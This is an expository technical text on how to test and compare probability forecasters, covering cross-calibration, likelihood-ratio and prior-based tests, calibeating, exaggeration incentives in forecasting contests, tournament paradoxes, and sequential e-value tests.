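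The odds are so high only because the forecaster who says 10 percent is so bad. An informed forecaster would say 50 percent, and the one who says 60 percent would fall behind him by 0.020 a day on average. After about 147 days, that average lead would correspond to odds of 20 to 1 in the informed forecaster's favor. The tester never sees this because no informed forecaster takes part.

A forecaster who wants to win can also bring a bad opponent with him. Suppose he says 50 percent every day, while his partner tosses a private coin each morning and says either 1 or 99 percent. The partner is badly wrong half the time, whatever the weather does, so the forecaster's average gain per day is

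0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.956 − 0.342 = 1.61.

His average lead amounts to 20 to 1 after two days. Feinberg and Stewart make the general point that the test of Al-Najjar and Weinstein has no power when all the forecasters choose their forecasts strategically, because it only compares forecasters.

The decoy would not help under cross-calibration. The decoy's coin sorts the days into two groups at random, so it rains about equally often in both, and the man who says 50 percent passes only if it rains on about half of all days. But uninformed forecasters can pass in other ways, depending on what they know about one another and whether they can coordinate.

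### A forecaster who knows his rivals' strategies

An uninformed forecaster can pass cross-calibration if he knows how his uninformed rivals choose their forecasts. Suppose his only rival announces 10–20 percent on odd days and 70–80 percent on even days. The forecaster can run the backcasting procedure separately for odd and even days, keeping a record for each. His forecasts are then calibrated on both kinds of day, whatever the weather. If the rival's rule is more complicated, the forecaster only needs more records, because he can still work out each morning what the rival will announce.

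If the rival randomises, the forecaster knows only the probability of each announcement. Feinberg and Stewart observe that once the rivals' strategies are fixed, cross-calibration is equivalent to testing one forecaster for calibration with checks that the tester selects partly at random. Lehrer showed in 2001 that an ignorant forecaster can pass tests of this type on every sequence of outcomes. The minimax argument applies again because the rivals' strategies are now part of the test.

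He could not do the same to an informed rival, who reports the true law, because knowing that rival's strategy would mean knowing the law. Proposition 2 implies that no single strategy can fake the test against more than a category one set of the rules that a non-randomising rival might follow. So even against uninformed rivals, he needs a different strategy for each opponent.

When no forecaster is informed, the tester can at best fail all but one of them. So if exactly one forecaster passes, he may be informed, or he may have known what the others would do.

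### Forecasters who share their random choices

Several uninformed forecasters can all pass the cross-calibration test if they coordinate, making the same random choices and announcing the same interval every day. Every profile then consists of identical forecasts, so the test reduces to the calibration test of a single forecaster, which anyone can pass by randomising.

In the earlier backcasting example, the forecaster says 40 percent with probability 1/4 and 50 percent with probability 3/4. Two forecasters with the same record always agree if they share one random draw. If they draw separately, they disagree with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 37.5 percent.

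Forecasters do not need to talk during the test to share their draws. They could write down a long list of random digits together beforehand, or use the winning numbers of a public lottery. Feinberg and Stewart therefore assume that coordination is impossible when they prove that a group cannot pass. They suggest that forecasters who can collude may not always want to, and leave open whether a tester could offer incentives that break up the group. Answering that would require a model of what each forecaster gains from passing, which their set-up does not include.

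### Forecasters who randomise separately

For forecasters who cannot coordinate, Feinberg and Stewart use a stricter version of their test, called the strict cross-calibration test. Its intervals do not overlap, even at their end points. With ten intervals, the first runs from 0 up to but not including 10 percent, the second runs from 10 up to but not including 20 percent, and only the last includes both of its end points. The frequency in each recurring profile must settle inside the interval that the forecaster announced.

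Proposition 4 concerns two or more uninformed forecasters who randomise separately. Whatever strategies they use, the set of outcome sequences on which at least two of them have any chance of passing the strict test together is of category one.

1. Because the intervals have no point in common, two forecasters can both pass only if they announce the same interval on all but finitely many days.
2. By the argument used for Proposition 2, this has a positive probability only if there is some finite history after which they are very likely, say 99 percent, to agree on every later day.
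3. Because they draw separately, the chance that they agree on a given day is a weighted average of the probabilities that one of them gives to the ten intervals. It cannot be larger than the largest of these. To agree with a probability of 99 percent, each must therefore give the same interval a probability of at least 99 percent. Feinberg and Stewart extend this to the whole future. If there are n intervals and the chance of agreeing forever is above η, then one particular path of forecasts has a probability of more than 1 − n(1 − η). With ten intervals and η = 0.99, that is 90 percent.
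4. The two forecasters are therefore almost following a fixed recipe with no randomness in it. Each finite history leads to at most one such recipe, and the finite histories form a countable list, so there are only countably many recipes.
5. By Proposition 3, a forecaster who follows a fixed recipe is calibrated only on a category one set of sequences. A countable union of such sets is also a category one set.

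A single uninformed forecaster can pass the calibration test by choosing his forecasts at random, because Nature cannot predict which forecast he will choose. Two uninformed forecasters who randomise independently cannot predict each other's choices either, so they can agree only if they stop randomising. Without randomisation, their forecasts are calibrated on few sequences of outcomes.

The proof still holds if the forecasters use their first forecasts to send each other random numbers, which they can do because a finite number of disagreements does not count against them. A finite exchange carries only a finite amount of randomness, so all it does is select one fixed recipe from a finite list. To keep randomising together, they would have to keep exchanging numbers, and each exchange risks another disagreement.

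Feinberg and Stewart's Corollary 1 turns this result about sequences into one about laws. Dekel and Feinberg showed that the laws giving positive probability to a category one set of sequences themselves form a category one set. So whatever strategies M uninformed forecasters use, at least M − 1 of them fail the strict test with probability one, except under a category one set of laws.

Some of the exceptions are ordinary. Suppose each day has a 73 percent chance of rain, independently of the others, and two people who know nothing about the weather both forecast by Laplace's rule. After a while both announce 70–80 percent every day, the frequency of rain settles at 73 percent, and both pass without coordinating or randomising. This is consistent with the corollary because all laws with independent days and a constant chance of rain together form a category one set. The corollary protects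 the tester against forecasters who try to pass whatever happens, but not against several who use the same sensible method on a process that suits it.

### Informed forecasters who fail the strict test

The strict test can reject an informed forecaster, which the ordinary test never does. In an example from Feinberg and Stewart, the true probability on day t is 1/n − 1/e^t, whatever happened before. With ten intervals, the formula is negative before day three, so the example has to start there. The probability is 5.0 percent on day three, 9.3 percent on day five and 9.995 percent on day ten. The informed forecaster correctly announces "below 10 percent" every day, but he fails because the frequency tends to exactly 10 percent, which is outside his interval.

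This problem arises only when the probability keeps rising towards the edge of an interval without reaching it. A constant probability does not cause it. If the probability is always 9.9 percent, the frequency settles inside the lowest interval, and if it is always exactly 10 percent, the informed forecaster announces the next interval, which contains it.

But a rival's forecasts can reveal such a pattern when it would otherwise be hidden. Suppose the true chance is 5 percent on odd days and follows Feinberg and Stewart's formula on even days. The informed forecaster passes when tested alone, because he always says "below 10 percent" and the overall frequency is 7.5 percent. Now suppose a rival says "below 10 percent" on odd days and "10 to 20 percent" on even days. The even days then form their own profile, in which the frequency tends to 10 percent, so the informed forecaster fails and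 the rival passes.

The tester has picked the wrong forecaster, but the mistake hardly matters to anyone using the forecasts, since the rival's error on even days becomes negligible within weeks. A tester who mainly wants to know who was informed should use the ordinary test, while one who mainly worries that none of the forecasters is informed has reason to prefer the strict one. Feinberg and Stewart note a similar tradeoff in the work of Olszewski and Sandroni, where a tester who accepts that some informed forecasters will fail can stop an uninformed one from delaying his rejection for as long as he likes.

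### The tester's own forecasts as a rival

The strict test still needs at least two forecasters, and one uninformed forecaster can pass it. A tester with only one forecaster, or a group that she suspects of collusion, can use her own beliefs as the rival. Each day she makes a forecast from her beliefs, then updates them on the outcome. She compares the likelihood of the outcomes under her forecasts with their likelihood under each forecaster's.

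*The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, by Olszewski and Pęski (2008), observes that the literature on testing experts does not specify how anyone benefits from learning which type of expert they face. A tester who uses forecasts to make decisions may not mind being fooled, as long as the impostor's forecasts lead her to decisions at least as good as those she would make using her own.

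Echenique and Shmaya's *You won't harm me if you fool me* gives a test for a decision-maker who already has a theory and is offered a new one. The new theory is guaranteed to pass if it is true. If it is false, it passes only when switching to it would not cause her substantial harm.

The likelihood ratio is a useful measure of harm because of a result that Stewart reports from their work. Suppose the decision-maker acts every day before she sees the outcome, and her payoff depends on both her action and the outcome. If she is patient, meaning that she cares almost as much about the distant future as about today, a false theory harms her only if the likelihood ratio against it grows without limit. This is because a few early errors matter little to someone who will act on the forecasts for a very long time, and a theory that keeps making harmful errors keeps losing likelihood.

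Echenique and Shmaya's test gives a guarantee about the payoff of one decision-maker at a time. It does not show that a theory that passes is true, and an ignorant forecaster may well pass it. They also consider a society whose members start from different theories and each test the newcomer's theory against their own. In some versions the society collectively accepts true theories and rejects false ones, but in others it rejects most theories, true or false.

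### Stewart's test against the tester's prior

Stewart makes the opposite choice. His test fails every impostor, as far as the tester can judge, and in return it fails some informed forecasters. The score after each day is the forecaster's likelihood ratio against the tester's own updated forecasts. The forecaster passes if two conditions hold:

- from some day on, the score stays above 1 by some margin, and
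- the sum of the squared differences between his forecasts and the tester's grows without limit.

A constant gap satisfies the second condition however small it is. With a gap of one point, each day adds 0.0001 to the total, which passes 1 after 10,000 days and keeps growing. A gap of 20/√t points on day t also satisfies the condition, but a gap of 20/t points does not, because its total never exceeds 0.07.

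Without a rule about differences, anyone who knew the tester's prior could easily pass. He would make forecasts unlike hers until his score rose above 1, then copy her forever. From the tester's point of view, his score behaves like the money of a gambler who places fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and raises his bets after each loss can have a chance as high as 1/1.01, or about 99 percent, of reaching $1.01, at which point he stops betting.

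The rule forces the forecaster to keep betting, and anyone who keeps placing large enough fair bets is eventually ruined. Stewart proves this using the square root of the score, which shrinks on average whenever the forecasts differ, as in the estimate of K. If the squared differences sum to infinity, the square root tends to zero, and so does the score. If the sum is finite, the forecaster fails the second condition.

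In his Proposition 1, ε is the probability, under the tester's prior, that her own forecasts approach the true probabilities fast enough for the squared differences to have a finite sum. An informed forecaster passes with probability 1 − ε, while an uninformed one passes with probability zero whatever strategy he uses, even though he knows the prior. Both probabilities are averages, under the tester's prior, over the laws she considers possible.

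The size of ε depends on how quickly the tester would learn without help.

| What the tester believes | Her own forecasts | ε | Informed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day Nature picks afresh between a 90 percent and a 10 percent coin | 50% every day | 0 | Passes |
| One coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 100 percent with equal chance | Laplace's rule | 0 | Passes |
| One coin, either 90 or 10 percent, chosen at the start | Close to the truth within days | 1 | Fails |

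In Stewart's own example, a single coin of unknown bias, the informed forecaster passes only narrowly. The tester eventually learns the bias, but not fast enough to make the informed forecaster fail. If the bias is 70 percent, the average squared error of Laplace's rule after t tosses is about 0.21/t. These errors add up to about 1.6 after 1,000 tosses and 3.0 after a million, and the total grows without limit. For the sum to be finite, the tester's error would have to shrink faster than 1/√t on almost all tosses.

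Stewart points out that if the tester believes one of two coins is chosen once, at the start, no other test can do much better, because an impostor who guesses the coin passes about half the time.

An informed forecaster fails the test if the true law is the tester's own average of the laws she considers possible, because the two would then make the same forecasts every day. The impossibility theorems therefore do not apply, since they assume that informed forecasters are likely to pass under every law.

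Stewart argues that these rejections do the tester little harm. If her forecasts converge that fast, the payoff she loses by following them instead of the informed forecaster's approaches zero as she becomes more patient. The rejections may matter more to a tester who must act well in the first month, since the informed forecaster was right from the first day.

Stewart's test also has the practical advantage that the tester needs no beliefs about how an impostor chooses his forecasts. She would need them if she instead started with a probability that the forecaster is informed and updated it as the record grows. Stewart adds that a tester could modify cross-calibration in the same way, by treating herself as one of the two forecasters and failing a rival whose forecasts become too close to hers.

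However, the guarantee against impostors is only as good as the tester's prior. Suppose she is convinced that heads has a 10 percent chance, but the coin is fair. A forecaster who says 60 percent every day will pass, because his score grows without limit and the gap between his forecast and hers stays at 50 points. Her beliefs have taken the place of the bad rival, so she can conclude only that his forecasts were better than hers.

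Pomatto's *Testable forecasts* (2021) drops the assumption that the tester has a prior and supposes only that she knows a set of laws that includes the true one. If some test that ends in finite time can reliably pass informed forecasters and resist faking on that set, then so can a likelihood test that compares the forecaster with a hypothetical Bayesian observer who has a suitable prior over the set. Among tests with the same record length and the same rate of wrongly rejecting informed forecasters, some likelihood test is the hardest to fake.

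## Copying a rival and playing to win

In both 2008 tests, the forecasters announce at the same time. A forecaster who spoke second could repeat his rival's forecast. In the two-coin example, the rival sees the coin and says 90 percent, and the copier then says 90 percent too. The likelihood ratio stays at 1, every forecast profile contains two identical forecasts, and the copier passes cross-calibration whenever his rival does.

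Some of the guarantees still hold when a forecaster can copy a rival. An informed forecaster still passes cross-calibration, because a rival who has heard today's forecast must still give his own before the weather is known. The theorem of Al-Najjar and Weinstein also holds, since the betting stall's prices are still fair to a customer who reads them before he bets. The theorem allows an uninformed forecaster to win if his forecasts are close to the truth, as a copier's are. But it no longer follows that every uninformed strategy loses under some law. Feinberg and Stewart's result that an uninformed forecaster fails on all but a category one set of laws also depends on simultaneous announcements.

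The copier can expect at best to tie a rival who knows the true probabilities. He can do better against a rival who knows a lot but reports it badly.

### Calibeating

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to beat such a rival by at least the amount of his miscalibration. The copier doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Each day he does the following:

1. He waits for the rival's forecast.
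2. He looks up all the earlier days on which the rival gave the same forecast.
3. He announces the share of those days on which it rained. If the rival has never used the number before, he may announce anything.

If the rival says 90 percent, and it rained on 28 of the 40 earlier days when he said 90 percent, the copier says 70 percent.

A rival's Brier score is the sum of his refinement score and his calibration score, which is the average squared calibration gap. Suppose the rival has used N different forecasts in t days. The copier's Brier score is then at most

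rival's refinement score + (N/t) × (ln(t/N) + 1).

The extra term tends to zero as the record grows, so in the long run the copier beats the rival by at least the rival's full calibration score. This holds for every sequence of weather and forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both.

The refinement score measures each day's weather against the final frequency of rain in its group. The copier can't know that frequency until the end, so he uses the frequency so far. Foster and Hart prove that this adds at most 1/i to his squared error on the i-th day of a group. Over n days, the additions total at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. The sum of these bounds over all groups is largest when the groups are equally big, and dividing it by t gives the extra term.

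The overconfident rival from the earlier example, who trusts his tip about the coin completely, illustrates the recipe. When he gives heads a 90 percent chance, it comes up 70 percent of the time.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with a tip | 90% or 10% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Copier, in the long run | 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
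| Someone who knows nothing | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rival's overconfidence exactly cancels the benefit of his tip, so he does no better than someone who always says 50 percent. The copier has no tip but is ahead of the rival on average after about 40 days. After 200 days the copier's expected Brier score is about 0.221, and the bound guarantees him a lead after about 300 days. Foster and Hart prove a version for the log score as well, so the copier would also win the likelihood test. He has to avoid forecasts of 0 and 100 percent early on. If he uses Laplace's rule to do this, his average lead corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 after about 30 days.

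The copier uses only the rival's sorting of the days, so he would do as well if the rival labelled them "red" and "blue" instead of giving numbers. He cannot guarantee a Brier score below the rival's refinement score, so he has no sure way to beat a calibrated rival.

Someone who sees the forecasts of two calibrated rivals can beat them both. In the earlier case, one rival sees the coin only on odd days and the other only on even days, so each has a Brier score of 0.17. A copier who groups the days by the pair of forecasts, as cross-calibration does, soon forecasts 90 or 10 percent every day, and his score approaches 0.09. Foster and Hart prove that this method beats any number of rivals at once, but each added rival multiplies the number of groups and the time the method takes.

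A copier's forecasts need not be calibrated, so a third forecaster who speaks after him could calibeat him in turn. Foster and Hart prevent this by having the copier randomise within each of the rival's groups, as in backcasting, so that his own forecasts are calibrated too. The rival can also apply this method to his own forecasts before announcing them, which would leave a copier almost nothing to gain.

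### Copying yesterday's forecast

Simultaneous announcements stop a forecaster from copying today's forecast, but he can still copy yesterday's.

Suppose the chance of rain is 70 percent every day. The informed forecaster always says 70 percent, while the copier says 50 percent on day one and 70 percent after that. From day two on, no test can tell them apart. If day one is dry, which happens 30 percent of the time, the copier takes a small lead in the likelihood ratio and keeps it forever. A tester who picks whoever is ahead will then choose the copier, but one who waits for odds of 20 to 1 will never reach a verdict.

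Slow change helps the tester very little. If the chance of rain stays near 50 percent but moves by one point a day, the copier is one point off every day, and the average lead over him takes about 15,000 days, or 41 years, to reach 20 to 1. Rare, large jumps help more. If the chance switches between 70 and 30 percent about once in 100 days, the copier is 40 points off on the day of each switch, and the average lead reaches 20 to 1 after about nine switches, or almost two and a half years.

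Copying fails when the probabilities are unrelated from one day to the next. A forecaster who repeats yesterday's 90 or 10 percent in the two-coin contest is wrong about the coin half the time, and the average lead against him is worth 20 to 1 within four days. His Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50 percent. Calibeating would protect him, because it also works with the rival's forecast from yesterday as today's label. He would find that heads comes up half the time whatever the rival said the day before, and settle on 50 percent.

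So copying a rival's forecast from yesterday succeeds only when yesterday's truth is a good guide to today's. In that case, a tester who wants good forecasts loses little by choosing the copier, because acting on the copier's forecasts is almost as good as acting on the rival's.

Copying does matter if the rival leaves. A tester who uses a contest to decide whom to keep will often dismiss the loser, and if the copier won, the loser was the source of his forecasts. Suppose the chance of rain then falls from 70 to 30 percent. The copier still says 70, so his expected Brier score is 0.37, while the rival's would have been 0.21 with a forecast of 30. An AI system that repeats a market's price has the same weakness when the market closes. The tester can't see this weakness in the contest record, because it covers only days when the copier had someone to copy.

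The tester can guard against this by keeping all forecasts sealed until the contest ends. The copier then has only the past weather to work from, and a large enough change in the probabilities before the end will expose him.

### Why a prize makes people exaggerate

So far the informed forecaster has always reported what he believes. Under a proper score, this gives him the best expected score, but a contestant competing for a prize cares only about finishing first.

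*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80 percent chance, another thinks 90 percent, and the better score wins. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she says 95 percent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80 percent by her own estimate. Her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.1825, but the prize depends only on beating the other forecaster.

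The other contestant can reason in the same way. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, find the equilibrium of a contest over a single event when only one of two forecasters knows the true probability. In the two-coin case, the informed forecaster's honest forecast is 90 or 10 percent and the other's is 50 percent. If both are honest, the uninformed forecaster wins one time in ten. If he instead says 0 or 100 percent at random, he beats an honest rival half the time. The informed forecaster therefore also exaggerates, saying 100 percent when he believes 90. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster wins 70 percent of the time and the uninformed forecaster 30 percent.

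The general result is older. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care partly about their own proper score and partly about beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. This makes a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident, along with any decision-maker who takes the reports at face value. But a decision-maker who knows how people exaggerate can correct for it. If the exaggeration is steady, one way is calibeating, which replaces each announced probability with how often the event has happened when that probability was announced.

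Contestants do play this way. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, runs an annual competition to forecast the games of the American college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

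Adding events does not always restore honest forecasting. A contestant who is far ahead does better to understate his confidence, since only bad luck can make him lose. Monroe and colleagues compare him to a sports team that slows the game down to protect its lead. In a contest of ten two-coin tosses against one rival who always says 50 percent, an informed forecaster who honestly says 90 or 10 wins about 96 percent of the time. If he says 70 or 30 instead, he wins about 99 percent of the time. Monroe and colleagues prove that when one forecaster is informed and the others are not, it is never an equilibrium for all of them to be nearly honest, however many events there are. This is because the informed one always gains by moving his forecasts halfway towards the others'.

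The gain becomes tiny in a long contest, because the informed forecaster is almost certain to win anyway. But his forecasts may still be 20 points off, which makes them less useful to the tester. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants stay approximately honest if each thinks he has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

Exaggeration can help someone who uses only the average of all the forecasts. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* explains that competing forecasters emphasise what only they know, which makes their forecasts less alike and can make the average more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues accept this for simple averages under a particular model of what forecasters know, but reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages in practice and can make use of honest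 reports.

### The prediction tournament paradox

A large contest can pick the wrong winner even if everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulates a tournament with 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent, with ten questions at each value. A contestant with an error of 10 points gives a probability 10 points too high or too low on each question, at random. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually wins. A contestant with an error of 10 points beats one with an error of 15 about 78 percent of the time, and one with an error of 20 about 92 percent of the time.

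Aldous then enters 300 contestants whose errors range evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner is most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never win.

His explanation is clearest if all 100 events are tosses of a fair coin. A perfect forecaster says 50 percent every time, and his squared errors add up to exactly 25. A contestant who says 40 or 60 percent at random expects 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so he has around a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. The best of 300 scores will be around 23. A forecaster who is always within 3 points of the truth has practically no chance of a score that good, because his forecasts barely differ from 50 percent. Contestants with errors of about 14 points have the best chance of reaching 23, roughly one in 400, and there are many of them.

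The effect depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous shifts the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, better contestants are more likely to win, as expected, though the winner is still less likely than one might think to be among the best few. He also points out that his contestants make independent errors, while real ones rely on much the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. This makes a weaker contestant less likely to win by luck.

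There is also evidence that real winners have skill and not just luck. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2 percent "superforecasters" and put them into elite teams. Aldous quotes a study by Mellers and colleagues which found that these people stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions for two more years. He still thinks his simulations give reason to scrutinise the assumption behind such selection, that a good tournament result is strong evidence of ability rather than luck.

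### Rules for a contest

The simplest remedy for exaggeration is to pay each forecaster according to their own proper score. Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers rarely do this, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to administer.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with one prize must award it partly by chance to always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Without chance, the contest has only as many possible results as contestants, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many numbers, so some changes to his forecast cannot affect whether he wins.

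Their first mechanism is a lottery in which each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning. The organiser then adds 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others, where the score is 1 minus the squared error. A contestant's report affects only his own score, so he maximises his chance by maximising his expected score, which he does by reporting what he believes. In the example of 80 against 90 percent, the first forecaster expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she reports 80 and 49.4 percent if she reports 95.

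The figure of 50.5 percent also shows how little the lottery favours the better forecaster. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest mechanism does better. Their second mechanism runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows. This mechanism needs far more events than comparing scores directly. If the true probability is always 70 percent and the rival says 50, the informed forecaster needs about 1,700 events for a 95 percent chance of winning, whereas about 60 would be enough if both were honest and the better Brier score won.

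The second mechanism keeps people honest only if they think the events are unrelated, so that news about one does not change their forecasts for another. Contestants may see the outcomes of earlier events, but the organiser must not draw any lotteries until all the forecasts are in. Neither mechanism works with the log score, which has no lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues show, again under mild conditions, that no single-prize contest that keeps forecasters honest can consistently favour the one who is more accurate by that measure. A tester who wants to use the likelihood ratio should therefore not attach a winner-take-all prize to it.

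A tester who wants to find the best of many forecasters should also run more than one round. In the fair-coin version of Aldous's tournament, about 40 of the 299 other contestants can be expected to beat the perfect forecaster. If only the top ten advance, he is out, but a second round for the top 60 would almost certainly include him. That round must use new questions, so that luck on the first set does not carry over. The contestant with a 14-point error who scored 23 can expect about 27 on the new questions, and the perfect forecaster will score 25 again.

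## Judging a finite record of forecasts

A tester with a few hundred resolved questions can compare two forecasters by the average difference between their scores, but she must then estimate how much of that difference is due to luck. The comparison works even if neither forecaster is knowledgeable, but the result depends on which questions and dates she includes and when she stops the test.

### Same questions, same dates

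Both forecasters must answer the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. A fully informed forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.0475 on events with a true probability of 95 percent and 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. Anyone who picks the easier questions will look better than an equally informed rival.

Scores also depend on when the forecasts were made. Suppose that a month before an election the government has a 70 percent chance of winning, and that by the eve of the vote the news has moved this to either 90 or 10 percent. A forecaster who always reports the true probability can expect a score of 0.21 for his forecast from a month ahead and 0.09 for the one from the eve. The tester should therefore fix a date for each question and use the latest forecast each person had given by then.

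The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the score, the questions and the dates before seeing any results.
2. For each question, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's.
3. Average these differences, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error.
4. Report the average with an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side, which covers the true average gap about 95 percent of the time.

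Subtracting the forecasters' scores question by question removes the luck they share. Suppose every event has a 70 percent chance, and one forecaster says 70 percent while the other says 60. The differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.092. If the two had answered separate sets of equally hard questions, the tester would need five times as many questions from each forecaster for the same precision.

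The choice of score can decide the winner when both forecasters are wrong. Suppose a flood has a 5 percent chance, and one forecaster says 0.1 percent while the other says 12 percent. The Brier score favours the first, whose forecast is off by 4.9 percentage points, over the second, whose forecast is off by 7. The log score strongly favours the second. Strähl and Ziegel point out that proper scores can disagree even about two calibrated forecasters.

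A tester who knows how the forecasts will be used can choose a score that fits that use. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use the fact that every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of simple scores, each based on one decision. For example, the simple score for a threshold of 1 percent suits someone who evacuates whenever the forecast is above 1 percent. The penalty is 0.01 for a needless evacuation and 0.99 for failing to evacuate before a flood. The average penalty is 0.0495 for the forecaster who says 0.1 percent and 0.0095 for the one who says 12 percent.

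### How many questions it takes

Take the forecasters who say 70 and 60 percent when the truth is 70. The second one's Brier score is 0.07 worse when the event happens and 0.13 better when it doesn't. On average he loses

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.049 − 0.039 = 0.010

per question. The standard deviation of 0.092 is nine times as large.

If the questions are independent, the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 320 questions. The tester then has only a 50 percent chance of getting an interval that excludes zero, because the observed gap is smaller than the expected gap half the time. An 80 percent chance requires an expected gap of 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 660 questions.

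| What the rival says when the truth is 70% | Average Brier gap | Questions for an even chance of excluding zero | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 80 | 165 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 320 | 660 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | 1,300 | 2,600 |

Halving the rival's error quadruples the number of questions needed to tell the forecasters apart, as it did for the likelihood test. Questions on which the forecasters agree add no evidence, so if they differ on only half the questions, the record has to be about twice as long.

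A tester who only has to pick the better of the two forecasters needs fewer questions. After 320 questions, the better forecaster is ahead about 97 percent of the time, although the interval for the difference between them still includes zero in half of such records.

### Questions that share their luck

These counts assume that the questions are independent, but the outcomes of real questions are often linked. One recession can decide dozens of questions about jobs, house prices and bankruptcies, and a forecaster who happened to expect it gets credit for all of them.

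Suppose 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the 300 questions give about as much information as 107 independent ones. If the observed gap is 0.010, the interval widens from (0.000, 0.020) to (−0.007, 0.027), and the tester needs about 1,850 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. The simplest way to allow for the correlation is to average the differences within each group and treat the 30 averages as the data.

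Monthly unemployment forecasts have no such groups, but each month's score difference may still resemble the previous month's. Economists often use a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It divides the average score difference by a standard error that includes the correlations between differences one month apart, two months apart and so on. If the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two forecasters are equally accurate.

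Correlations between distant months are hard to estimate, so the usual versions give them less weight and ignore them beyond some cut-off. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between neighbouring months, 0.09 two months apart, and so on. In a long record, the variance of the average is then 1.86 times what it would be for independent months. With weights that fall in equal steps to zero at four months, the formula gives only 1.55 times, so the interval is too narrow. Henzi and Ziegel warn that the choice of variance estimate can dramatically affect whether such tests are valid.

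The Diebold–Mariano test also relies on approximations that hold only for long records. As Choe and Ramdas note in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, it assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout. It also assumes that the tester fixed the record's length in advance.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

Most testers check the results before the end. If they stop at the first significant result, each extra check makes them more likely to wrongly conclude that one forecaster is better. Henzi and Ziegel simulated 600 questions on which two forecasters had the same expected Brier score. A test designed to have a 5 percent false positive rate had a 12 percent rate when the tester ran it after 150, 300, 450 and 600 questions and stopped at the first significant result.

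A bet avoids this, because Ville's inequality holds however often the gambler checks his balance. *Testing by betting* (Shafer, 2020) proposes betting as a general way to report evidence. Someone who doubts a weather forecaster starts with $1 and bets against the forecasts each day at the prices they imply, never risking more than he has. If he has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster, even if the forecaster chose each day's forecast on a whim.

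In the betting stall example, the customer's forecast determined his bets. Shafer shows that, conversely, every such bet implies a forecast. Suppose the forecaster says that rain has a 70 percent chance, and the doubter pays $1 for a bet that returns $1.20 if it rains and 53 cents if it doesn't. The price is fair by the forecaster's probabilities, because 0.7 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.53 is 1, up to rounding. The two terms of this sum, 0.84 and 0.16, are therefore themselves a forecast. The doubter has bet like someone who thinks rain has an 84 percent chance, and his return is again a likelihood ratio.

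Henzi and Ziegel turn this into a test of score differences. Suppose the tester wants to challenge the claim that the forecaster who says 60 percent has an expected Brier score at least as good as that of the one who says 70. The two expected scores are equal when the true probability is 65 percent, halfway between the forecasts, so the claim is equivalent to saying that the true probability is 65 percent or less. The tester bets against it at odds that would be fair if the probability were exactly 65 percent. If she thinks it is 70 percent, her money is multiplied by 0.7/0.65 = 1.077 when the event happens and by 0.3/0.35 = 0.857 when it doesn't. She does the same on the next question with new forecasts and a new midpoint, and multiplies the factors together.

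In statistics, her balance is called an e-value, a quantity that cannot be negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the claim is true. She may stop whenever she likes and reject the claim if the balance has reached 20, even if neither forecaster is right.

She stakes a seventh of her money on each question. Staking all of it would raise her average gain from 1.1 percent to 7.7 percent per question, but she would be ruined the first time the event failed to happen. Shafer recommends maximising the average logarithm of the balance, a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, because this makes the balance grow fastest over many bets.

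Her freedom to stop requires a longer record. If the true probability is 70 percent, her average log balance reaches the log of 20 after about 530 questions, while the average gap reaches the threshold of a one-sided 5 percent test of fixed length after about 230. She also has to guess the true probability when she bets. In one study, Henzi and Ziegel placed the guess halfway between the midpoint and the challenger's forecast. Here that guess would be 67.5 percent, and it would raise the 530 questions to about 720.

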